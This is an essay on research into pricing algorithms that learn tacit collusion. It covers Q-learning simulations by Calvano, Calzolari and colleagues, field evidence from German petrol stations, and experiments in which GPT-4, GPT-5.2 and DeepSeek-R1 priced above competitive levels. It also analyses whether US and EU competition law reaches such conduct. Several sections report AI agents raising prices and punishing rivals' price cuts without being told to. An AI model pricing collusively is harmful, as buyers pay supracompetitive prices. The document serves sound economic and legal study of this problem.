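# Giacomo Calzolari's work and the competition-law debate on collusion by pricing algorithms

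## What did Calzolari and his co-authors find, and how strong is the evidence?

Giacomo Calzolari is a professor of economics at the European University Institute in Florence. In 2020, he and his colleagues Emilio Calvano, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published computer simulations in which pricing programs came to charge high prices and punish price cuts without being told to.

Airlines and hotels have used pricing software for decades, and online marketplaces have spread it to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, where more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Older programs follow a rule, written by a person, that sets the next price based on what the program observes, such as rivals' last prices. A learning algorithm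 changes its own pricing rule by trial and error to raise profit, and its programmer specifies little beyond that goal. If several competitors each use one, the programs might settle on high prices together. Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits agreements and similar contacts between firms, but firms using these programs may have had no contact.

### What economists mean by collusion

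Economists use the word "collusion" only for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for undercutting. The resulting price is supracompetitive, meaning higher than firms would set if each competed independently. High prices alone are not enough to show collusion, because firms could also get them by lobbying the government for a price floor, as Harrington (2019) points out in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Collusion is tacit when firms reach it without communicating, by watching and anticipating one another.

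Harrington illustrates the logic with a table of profits. Two sellers of identical books can each charge a low or a high price. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If both charge the high price, each earns 4. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. If they set prices only once, both will charge the low price, because it earns more whatever the other does.

Now suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, and each charges the high price but responds to any undercutting by charging the low price for two periods before going back. Each also values profit in any period at 0.95 of the same profit one period earlier. Over three periods, undercutting earns 6 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 2, or about 9.7. Keeping to the high price earns 4 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.95² × 4, or about 11.4, so neither seller undercuts.

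This result depends on the numbers assumed. If low prices lasted only one period, cheating would earn slightly more than colluding, 7.9 against 7.8. A seller that gave next period's profit a weight of 0.3 would cheat even if low prices lasted two periods. A seller with no record of its rival's last price could not punish cheating at all. Collusion therefore needs both patience and memory, and experimenters can test for it by removing either one.

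### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could find such a rule by themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In their baseline market, two firms sold similar but distinct products, and each firm's program could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program had one period of memory, so a "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 estimates per program.

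After every period the program revises a single estimate, the one for the price it has just charged in the situation it has just faced. It blends the old estimate with the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best move it now expects to have:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, π the profit and *s′* the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far new experience overrides old, and was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ was 0.95, as in the worked example.

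A program that always chose the price it currently rated best would never discover a better one, so each program also tried prices at random, constantly at first and then less and less. Because its rival was experimenting too, what each program was learning about kept changing, and no theorem guarantees that two such programs will ever settle on fixed strategies. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, stopping each one once the price that each program rated best in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all the sessions reached that point.

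To measure the outcome they used the profit gain, a scale on which 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of full collusion:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

The profit gain is the average profit per firm after the programs settle, minus the competitive profit, divided by the most that collusion could add. It was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Early laboratory experiments with human subjects had found tacit collusion often among two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though in some later experiments people's results were closer to those of the programs.

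The result held under many variations of the experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent. Unequal costs and random swings in demand lowered it somewhat. A competitor that entered and left the market at random weakened the result most. The gain fell below 60 percent, punishments became mild, and a sizable fraction of price cuts were profitable.

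### The forced price cut

None of this yet shows collusion in Harrington's sense. To test for it, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. After that, both programs followed the rules they had learned.

When one program cut its price, a price war followed. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the fully collusive price about 1.92. Where both programs had settled at 1.78, for instance, the rival responded by cutting its price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within 5 to 7 periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and in the 1.78 example it reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent.

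After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs dropped their prices even further in the next period. The program that had made the first cut did this even though its rival had just been charging the high price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a short account for lawyers, Calvano and Calzolari treat a program's reaction to its own price cut as a distinctive sign of genuine collusion. The further drop is hard to explain if the programs were merely drifting back to their earlier prices after a disturbance.

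The experimenters also tested two conditions for collusion by reducing the weight the programs put on future profits and, separately, by removing their memory. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 of those percentage points. Programs without memory had a profit gain only slightly higher than the grid would explain.

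Lawyers therefore paid more attention to the punishment than to the price. If a program charges too much because it has missed a profitable price cut, its owner will replace it, and the problem should fade as software improves. Better software will not solve the problem when a program charges a high price because undercutting would be unprofitable, since that program is already working well for its owner. The conduct has the economic substance of a cartel, yet the programs were not instructed to collude and could communicate only through their prices. This is autonomous algorithmic collusion, and Harrington had already argued that US law on agreements would not cover it.

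Calzolari and his co-authors acknowledge that their programs learned slowly. At the midpoint of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, and hundreds of thousands of periods would take years even if each lasted only a few minutes. Profits began to rise well before the programs settled. In an earlier version of the simulations, with only two prices, the programs took 165,000 periods on average to move from competition to collusion, which Harrington converts to 115 days at one period a minute.

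Firms might avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulator before release. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners, and the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Each program had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level. The market in the study was also highly simplified, with no lasting shocks to one firm's costs or demand that could make an innocent price cut look like cheating. The competing programs were all of one type, which may have made coordination easier.

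### Genuine or spurious?

The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes challenged the 2020 study's conclusion by running Q-learning programs in markets where collusion could not work. Some of the programs had no memory, and others were set to maximize only current profit. The products were identical, so prices should have fallen to cost, but they stayed well above it. If programs that cannot collude also end up with high prices, the high prices in the 2020 study may have come from failed learning rather than collusion.

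Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the difference to how the programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had started theirs with profit estimates set far too high. Each price such a program tries earns less than estimated, so it switches to another until the estimates become realistic, and then it stops experimenting. The 2020 programs started from neutral estimates and explored at random. Calvano and colleagues ran both methods in the same market, with a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2. When the programs had no memory, those that explored at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with high estimates kept prices substantially higher.

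The contrast was just as clear when the algorithms had one period of memory. Those with optimistic starting values charged high prices even when future profits had almost no weight. Those that explored at random priced competitively when future profits had little weight, and earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when the weight was high enough. Only the high prices of the second group depended on punishment.

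That is a good answer for the 2020 experiment, but it is less reassuring about real markets, because identical-looking high prices can have either cause, depending on a setting that an engineer picks and no outsider sees. Epivent and Lambin had also shown that the 2020 programs punish a rival for *raising* its price as well as for cutting it. In the 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply, correctly, that some textbook collusive strategies do the same, but they too find it odd that trial and error should lead to such a strategy.

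Other critics accept that Q-learning programs can learn collusive strategies but deny that this matters in practice. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works. They argue in the published version that collusion emerges only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also requires competitors to commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment and give it the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. In their view, so much synchronisation would itself suggest an explicit cartel agreement.

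The objection about time is strong against Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues had conceded most of it in their 2020 article. It is weaker against learning algorithms in general. In work by Frick, reported in the 2023 paper, a more modern type of program learned to collude genuinely, and much faster. The two sides disagree about whether a rival could outplay these programs partly because they are considering different stages of learning. Calvano and colleagues found very little room to exploit a program once it had finished learning, and left open what a clever rival could do to it before then.

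### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot establish whether pricing algorithms collude in real markets. The best field evidence comes from German petrol retailing, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for the abrupt changes in pricing behaviour that automation would produce. They found most of these changes around the time the software arrived. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, the study used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

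Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted.

The pattern of the rise in margins is stronger evidence than the rise itself. If the software had simply been better at reading demand, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rival and at lone adopters, but they did not. Still, the researchers inferred adoption rather than observing it, and a rise in margins is not direct evidence of punishment. Calvano and colleagues caution in their 2023 paper that such field studies typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. The German result is consistent with autonomous algorithmic collusion, but also with learning errors that pushed prices in the same direction, or with software deliberately designed to avoid price wars.

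### Language models as price setters

The argument about how long algorithms take to learn applies differently to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in essentially the same market as the 2020 paper. Two copies set prices for 300 periods and could affect one another only through those prices. The instructions asked each copy to maximise long-run profit and mentioned neither collusion nor retaliation. Prices ended above the competitive level.

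Profits depended on the wording of the instructions. They were close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. They were lower, but still supracompetitive, when the instructions reminded the model that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. When asked directly, models given either wording said that a lower price sells more, so the reminder did not work by giving them new information.

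To look for the mechanism, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, the price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. This shows that the written plans influence prices, which is more than most studies of model reasoning establish. But the evidence of punishment is weaker than in the 2020 experiment. It rests on the models' statistical tendency to follow the rival's last price, and even under the more collusive wording, a rival's cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of only about one cent in the next period. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Fish and colleagues did not force a price cut.

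The August 2026 version adds a rerun on GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, under the more collusive wording. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The profit gain was therefore about 43 percent, half of what Q-learning reached, but it took 300 periods instead of hundreds of thousands.

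It is less clear whether such collusion would survive among dissimilar sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature of the sellers at a time. They instructed "patient" models to maximise profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
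| One patient model, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program with its rule frozen | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth and fifth competitor. This supports the concern in the 2020 article that similar programs collude more easily. The exception was a difference in model size, where the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

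The two sets of experiments differ on whether short-sightedness leads models to price competitively. Keppo and colleagues found that two short-sighted models do, as theory predicts. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly moved (1.685 against 1.689), and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often than before. Fish and colleagues guess that the wording may have drawn the models' attention to the future it was meant to make them discount. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, but too recently to have produced public data on the scale of the German petrol study.

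## Does collusion between learning algorithms count as an agreement under US or EU law?

Collusion between learning algorithms probably does not count as an agreement under US or EU law if the programs only observe and set prices. American case law clearly supports this view. The EU prohibition is wider, and the EU's highest court has not yet ruled on programs that learned to collude by themselves, so European lawyers disagree more.

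### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat all three as a single concept, "agreement", though the statute does not use that word. The Supreme Court described an agreement in 1946 as a unity of purpose or "a meeting of minds", and in 1984 as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

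Taken literally, those phrases would cover a good deal of tacit collusion. Two booksellers who both hold a high price, each expecting the other to punish a cut, knowingly share a common scheme. But courts also ask how the firms reached their understanding. In Harrington's account, communication leads to collusion, which leads to supracompetitive prices. The high prices are lawful, and so is collusion in the economists' sense. Firms break the law only by communicating in order to coordinate. A plaintiff must therefore offer evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and those who succeed have almost always had evidence of some overt communication. That communication can fall well short of an explicit promise, provided that rivals express their intentions and rely on each other's.

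In a 1988 appeal, Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explained why courts tolerate firms taking account of one another when they set prices without an agreement. He did not consider this desirable, but he thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", because no court can sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

Harrington also argues that collusion itself is hard to prove. If one petrol station repeatedly raises its price and its neighbour follows, wholesale prices may have risen for both, or the first station may have been inviting the second to collude, and the second accepted. To tell which happened, a court would need to know what the managers were thinking, which courts can rarely infer from price data. If collusion itself were illegal, firms could not predict whether a court would convict them, so the ban would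 deter less.

Harrington then supposes that learning algorithms set the prices instead of the managers. Two managers each adopt one, unaware that the other has done so. Neither can understand how the software works, but both keep using it because profits rise. The programs use only past prices, sales and other data that would exist under competition, so nobody has communicated. The managers did not foresee collusion, so they share no understanding that they will restrict competition. They would still have no such understanding if they later found out that the other firm also uses an algorithm.

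A company can be guilty of an antitrust offence that its employees committed against its orders, so it might also be responsible for an agreement made by its software, if software can make one. Harrington doubts that it can, and borrows an argument from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside think the person speaks the language. Similarly, programs could end up coordinating prices by reacting to each other without understanding that they were restricting competition. For an agreement, each program would also have to understand that the other was charging a high price on the understanding that both would.

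The result is the agreement gap, in which buyers pay collusive prices although nobody has made the agreement that Section 1 requires. Harrington quotes an objection from Gosselin and others that software is always the product of its programmers, who could have programmed it to comply with the Sherman Act. He replies that compliance means not communicating, so a program that coordinates only through its prices does what human managers may lawfully do.

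That reply is the strongest part of his case, and it does not depend on Searle. The claims about mental states are less convincing now. A manager who buys a learning algorithm today can read the 2020 experiment and foresee that prices may rise. Language models write plans about avoiding price wars, which makes it harder to treat pricing software as matching symbols without understanding them. But neither development creates an agreement. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a firm may lawfully raise its price expecting competitors to follow, so long as it does not communicate with them about it.

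### Concerted practices in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions of their trade associations and "concerted practices". An agreement requires a "concurrence of wills", much as it does in the United States. In *Bayer*, the European Court of Justice found no agreement where a drug maker had unilaterally limited supplies to wholesalers, a policy it could carry out without their help. Collusion that algorithms reach autonomously is therefore more likely to count as a concerted practice than as an agreement.

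The European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice in *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 judgment on the sugar industry, as one in which firms stop short of an agreement but "knowingly" substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Each firm must decide its own policy independently. In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the Court restated that firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what competitors do or will probably do. But they may not have any direct or indirect contact by which they influence a competitor's conduct or disclose their own plans, if the object or effect of that contact is to create abnormal conditions of competition.

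In *T-Mobile*, representatives of the five Dutch mobile operators met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commission they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice, and that the authority did not have to show any effect on consumer prices. It also told national courts to presume that firms that have concerted and stay in the market take account of what they learned from one another, unless the firms prove otherwise.

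This is a much easier case to win than an American one, but the presumption, which links contact to later conduct, helps an authority only after it has shown that the firms concerted. Programs that only read published prices have had no contact of the usual kind. *Algorithms and Competition*, from France's Autorité de la concurrence, likewise describes "some kind of communication" as necessary for a violation.

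In *Wood Pulp II* (*A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities*, 1993), the European Court of Justice came close to the question of whether a price itself can count as contact between competitors. The European Commission had found that forty wood pulp producers and three of their trade associations concerted on prices. The producers announced prices to customers every quarter, news of them spread within days, and for long periods the announced prices were identical. According to the Commission, the producers had deliberately set up this system to find out what their competitors would charge next.

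The Court held that the announcements were not an infringement in themselves, because a producer that announces a price to its buyers still cannot be sure what its competitors will do. It also held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if nothing else can plausibly explain it. The Court had seemed more willing to rely on such conduct in the earlier *Dyestuffs* case, where it said that parallel behaviour could be strong evidence of a concerted practice if it led to conditions that were not normal for the market.

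In *Wood Pulp II* the Court's experts found another explanation for the parallel prices. Producers hesitated to cut prices because they knew the others would follow, and hesitated to raise them because the others might not. This is very close to what economists call tacit collusion. If it is ordinary market behaviour among pulp producers, it is hard to see why it should become a concerted practice when two programs learn it by trial and error. A shop's current price also reveals less about its future prices than an announcement of next quarter's price would.

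The Court relied on the uncertainty that remained after each announcement. An enforcer could argue that two programs that have settled on fixed pricing rules may leave very little uncertainty, but would still have to persuade the Court that the programs removed it through contact rather than observation, and that somebody did so "knowingly".

### Four scenarios

Pricing software can contribute to high prices in several ways, and existing law easily covers some of them. In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, written several years before the 2020 experiment, the law professors Ezrachi and Stucke distinguished four of these ways. Their examples of self-learning machines included a Google program that had learned to play Atari games, but no experiment with pricing.

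| Scenario | What happens | Does existing law reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People form a cartel and use software to run it | Yes, as an ordinary cartel |
| Hub and spoke | Many competitors let the same algorithm set their prices | Sometimes, depending on its purpose and effects |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately designs software to follow price rises and punish cuts, expecting rivals to do likewise | Not as an agreement, but perhaps under other provisions |
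| Autonomous machine | Each firm separately tells a learning program to maximise profit, and the programs arrive at high prices | Unclear, with no evidence of agreement or intent |

Later writers often call the autonomous machine the "Digital Eye", as Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, does.

Ezrachi and Stucke describe a case from the early 1990s in which the US government accused airlines of negotiating fares through a shared computer system. The airlines attached first and last ticket dates to their fares. These dates meant little to travellers, but other airlines could read them as proposals to raise a fare or end a discount. Harrington's argument does not cover programs that post extra information of this kind. A learning algorithm that could post such information might learn to use it in the same way, and its owner would then have a much weaker defence.

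Ezrachi and Stucke suggest using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act against the predictable agent, because it prohibits unfair practices and does not require an agreement. The Commission has lost cases brought this way. Under the test from one of them, *Ethyl*, it would need to show an agreement to use a facilitating device, an anticompetitive purpose, or the lack of an independent business reason. Firms will usually have a business reason for using software that reacts faster than their staff. In Europe, Ezrachi and Stucke suggest Article 102, on abuse of a dominant position. Calvano and colleagues see less that is new in this scenario, because they think programmers who write a tit-for-tat rule into the software have moved the collusion from the pricing stage to the programming stage. The instructions may even be easier to find there, but if each firm decided separately to use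 such a rule, there is still no agreement.

With the autonomous machine, evidence of intent disappears too. Ezrachi and Stucke assume that the designers see tacit collusion as one of many possible outcomes and cannot predict whether or when it will happen. That assumption is weaker for a firm that has read the 2020 results and tested its program against copies of itself before using it. Such a firm looks much more like the owner of a predictable agent. Its knowledge could matter under Section 5 but would not amount to the agreement that Section 1 requires.

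Ezrachi and Stucke think firms could be liable where the evidence of intent is very strong. Their example is Athena Capital Research, a trading firm that named its algorithm Gravy, wrote about "owning the game" in internal emails, and paid a $1 million penalty in 2014. But Athena was accused of manipulating share prices, which a firm can do alone, so although the case shows how emails can prove intent, it has little bearing on whether two firms agreed.

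### Are the reasons for tolerance still good?

In a July 2020 article for competition lawyers, Calvano and colleagues drew on their experimental result to argue that pricing algorithms weaken three reasons why most countries tolerate tacit collusion. First, people rarely manage it. Second, authorities would struggle to detect it, so a strict policy would condemn many innocent firms, while a lenient one would let few guilty ones escape. Third, even if an authority did find it, nobody knows what the remedy would be.

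Calvano and colleagues suggest that collusion may be less rare among pricing algorithms than among people. They compare pricing to chess and Go, where learning programs now vastly outperform people. A firm measures success in pricing by profit, and competitors earn the most when they collude, so programs may become better at colluding than people and improve further as the technology does. They concede that there is no clear evidence that algorithms collude more readily than humans.

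The analogy with chess and Go is weak because in those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and a strong program remains strong against an unfamiliar opponent. Sellers can collude only if their rivals cooperate. The trained programs in the 2020 experiment lost most of their collusive profit when they were paired with new partners. More capable programs do not reliably collude more either, since GPT-5.2 earned a smaller share of the collusive profit than the far simpler Q-learning programs did.

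Calvano and colleagues suspect that the usual obstacle to collusion is coordination among dissimilar firms in complicated markets. Faster responses would not remove that obstacle, although Ezrachi and Stucke put much weight on speed because algorithms can answer a price cut almost at once, which leaves little to gain from cheating. The comparison with human subjects in laboratory markets is better evidence than the comparison with chess, but experiments with people have produced conflicting results, so we can say at most that collusion without communication may be less rare than the law has assumed.

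The reply on detection is stronger. An authority can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, for instance by forcing a price cut and watching for punishment. It cannot rerun a human manager's decisions in this way. Testing should protect innocent firms, because the authority would no longer have to rely on a suspicious price pattern to decide the case. It would do less to uncover guilty firms, since the authority needs a reason to suspect collusion before it demands the software. The test would also have to include the rivals' programs, because the learned behaviour depended so much on the partner.

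As a remedy, Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could tell firms to stop using algorithms that have shown a strong tendency to collude. People, by contrast, cannot forget how to collude tacitly once they have learned. The proposal partly answers Breyer, because a court can order a firm to withdraw a program without telling it to ignore its competitors, but the replacement may also learn to collude.

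Even if all three replies succeeded, they would show only that legislators have less reason to tolerate tacit collusion. A judge applying Section 1 would still need evidence that firms using learning algorithms had made an agreement. Calvano and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and say it is still difficult to tell whether policy should change. They also note, in the firms' favour, that people who collude tacitly know what they are doing, whereas a firm's algorithm may collude without anyone having intended it, and such conduct could hardly be a crime.

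### Scholars who deny the gap

Some scholars think the problem is too small to matter. Calvano and colleagues cite Ulrich Schwalbe and Thibault Schrepel for the view that there have been few cases and that the traditional tools can deal with them. Schrepel's 2020 article is titled *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*. They have a point about the cases, and Calvano and colleagues agree that most involved people who had formed a cartel in the usual way and then used software to run it. But the lack of cases is weak evidence about autonomous collusion. Authorities prosecute conduct that they can find and believe to be illegal, so one would expect few cases if there is a gap in the law. Doubts about how quickly programs learn, and whether dissimilar ones can coordinate, are better reasons for scepticism.

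Luca Calzolari (2021), in *The Misleading Consequences of Comparing Algorithmic and Tacit Collusion*, takes almost the opposite view. He is an EU lawyer at the University of Turin, not the economist of the 2020 experiment. He considers the problem real and argues that Article 101 already covers it. In ordinary tacit collusion, he says, firms respond to existing market conditions, whereas firms that design algorithms to maximise profit help create the conditions in which collusion can occur, so they do more than adapt intelligently. He also argues that liability under EU competition law is nearly strict, so intention plays only a limited role. He concludes that courts should presume a concerted practice when such algorithms end up colluding. The firms could avoid liability by proving that there was no concerted practice or that their conduct qualifies for the exemption in Article 101(3).

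His distinction is real, but the case law gives it little support. In *Wood Pulp II* the Commission also argued that the producers had created the transparency that let them follow one another, but the Court found no infringement in the announcements themselves. He is only partly right about intention. Under *T-Mobile*, intention is not essential when a court decides whether a concerted practice restricts competition, but the court must first find a concerted practice, and the definition of that still includes the word "knowingly". His presumption would also go further than the one in *T-Mobile*, because the Court there presumed only that firms acted on information they had exchanged, whereas he would have courts presume the concertation itself.

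Two more recent articles suggest that this is far from settled law. Ramos Zaga (2026), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion under Article 101 TFEU*, also proposes a rebuttable presumption, but starts from the opposite premise, that fully autonomous collusion does not fit the existing legal categories. Brambilla calls for courts to reinterpret Article 101 in light of its purpose, which suggests that the usual reading is not enough.

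Luca Calzolari's argument about procedure is stronger. The Commission can accept binding commitments from firms to address competition concerns without establishing an infringement. It could use this power to negotiate changes to pricing software while the meaning of "concerted practice" remains in dispute. However, it would have less bargaining power against a firm that expected to win in court.

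## How do courts and authorities treat pricing algorithms, and who would be liable?

When Brambilla reviewed the European cases, no EU or national authority had punished firms for collusion that their programs learned independently. The decided cases involve people who used software to run a cartel, or rivals who relied on the same platform or vendor. Authorities have published only opinions on separate programs that learn to collude on their own, and most authorities consider the danger possible but unproven.

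### What the authorities have concluded

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took up algorithmic collusion in June 2017, three years before Calvano and colleagues published their experiment. Its roundtable, described in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), discussed the concern that algorithms make it easier to sustain collusion without a formal agreement or human interaction. In the background paper, Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső (2017) asked whether agencies should revise the traditional concept of agreement. They had little evidence, and according to a summary by the law firm CMS, also titled *Algorithms and Collusion*, they acknowledged that their approach was theoretical and wanted a cost-benefit analysis before any regulation.

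In the European Union's contribution to the roundtable, *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), the European Commission considered extending the legal idea of communication to cover two programs that interact so often that they learn to "decode" each other. It doubted that this would work, because a firm that observes a rival's price and draws its own conclusions is not obviously communicating, but it did not rule out that newer kinds of interaction might qualify. It also saw good reasons to keep tacit collusion lawful. Banning it would require an enforceable rule that firms ignore market prices, the same problem Breyer raised.

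The Commission also gave economic reasons for doubt. Tacit collusion requires fairly similar products, enough spare capacity to fight a price war, and a decision by each firm that colluding is better than competing. The 2020 experiment weakened the case for the last condition, because the programs reached a profitable high price without anyone deciding to collude. It did not test the need for spare capacity, because the simulated firms could always serve every customer they attracted.

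In 2023 the Commission issued new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Maria Giacalone (2024), in an article also called *Algorithmic Collusion*, quotes the Commission's warning that exchanging information about future prices is particularly likely to lead to collusion. Two programs that only read posted prices do not exchange such information.

The OECD returned to the subject the same year and could now cite the experiment. *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) cites it and two other Q-learning studies to show that programs can reach supracompetitive prices without communicating, but also includes the objection of Den Boer and colleagues that such learning is slow and often fails. OECD staff knew of no real case of autonomous collusion and found no conclusive evidence that it was a significant problem, but thought existing law might not cover it if it occurred.

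The OECD staff thought the biggest threat came from competitors buying software from the same vendor, and cited the German petrol study in support. That study is weak support for this point, because Assad and colleagues could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has changed its practice more than its view of the law. Its 2018 paper, *Pricing algorithms research, collusion and personalised pricing*, contained no legal analysis. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018), the CMA concluded that the most immediate risk was a common intermediary that set prices for several competitors, perhaps without realising that it was coordinating them. In its 2021 paper, *Algorithms*, the CMA still described autonomous collusion as a theoretical concern, but it told companies to be ready to answer for what their algorithms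 bring about, especially if the outcome is anticompetitive. The law firm Bristows noted that it was still unclear whether an authority could ever infer collusion from market outcomes alone and, if so, what liability the firms using the algorithms should bear.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) lists the 2020 experiment among studies that support concern, but adds that researchers have reached no overall consensus. The CMA then goes through the four scenarios of Ezrachi and Stucke. It calls an ordinary cartel run by software "unambiguously illegal", warns that exchanging information through a common vendor can be illegal, and says that the conduct of predictable agents is illegal if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. It says only that autonomous systems may learn to coordinate, and gives no opinion on whether that would be lawful.

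The CMA is screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It offers leniency to firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Leniency and rewards depend on somebody knowing about the cartel, and perhaps nobody does if two programs have learned to collude by themselves.

The CMA also advises firms that price with language models to test how prompt wording affects the results, and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. This is sensible given how much the prompts mattered in Fish and colleagues' experiments. But the CMA presents it as an optional precaution and does not say that a firm that ignores it breaks the law.

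### Hotel rooms and rents

American courts have come closest to the subject in two lawsuits over Rainmaker, Cendyn's software that recommends room rates to casino hotels several times a day. Guests sued Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn* and Atlantic City hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, and the trial judges dismissed both complaints. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of *Gibson*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. Three months later the Third Circuit ruled for the Atlantic City guests on appeal in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026).

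| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that the software pooled it | The software allegedly used every hotel's current prices and occupancy to advise its rivals |
| Following the advice | No allegation that hotels had to accept it | Hotels allegedly accepted it 90 percent of the time and needed special permission to override it |
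| Result | The court upheld the dismissal | The court revived the claim |

The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) that the two courts applied the same rules to different allegations. That seems right. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke theory by the time of the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them.

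A hub-and-spoke case requires a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves, in addition to their separate dealings with the vendor. The Atlantic City guests had no direct proof of one, so they had to show that the hotels behaved alike and that other facts pointed to an agreement. They alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. That is odd for casino hotels, which have an extra reason to fill rooms because guests gamble. The guests also alleged that every hotel knew its rivals were giving the software the same kind of private data, and that a Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

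The trial judge had found the guests' claim unconvincing, partly because the hotels signed up at different times over fourteen years. The Third Circuit replied that collusion could have begun later, as more competitors shared data and the software improved. It also did not require the guests to explain how the software worked before they had a chance to see it. The ruling only lets the case continue. The court took the allegations as true and made no finding about Rainmaker itself.

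The judges reasoned that the scheme would work only if each hotel knew the others would not cut their rates, and they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. That sentence would be misleading if a later court took it out of context. The explanation may be collusion in the economists' sense, but that includes tacit collusion, which needs no agreement, and the court had acknowledged earlier in the opinion that sellers in concentrated markets may hesitate to undercut one another. The case against the hotels goes further because of the private data and the hotels' alleged knowledge that everyone was supplying it.

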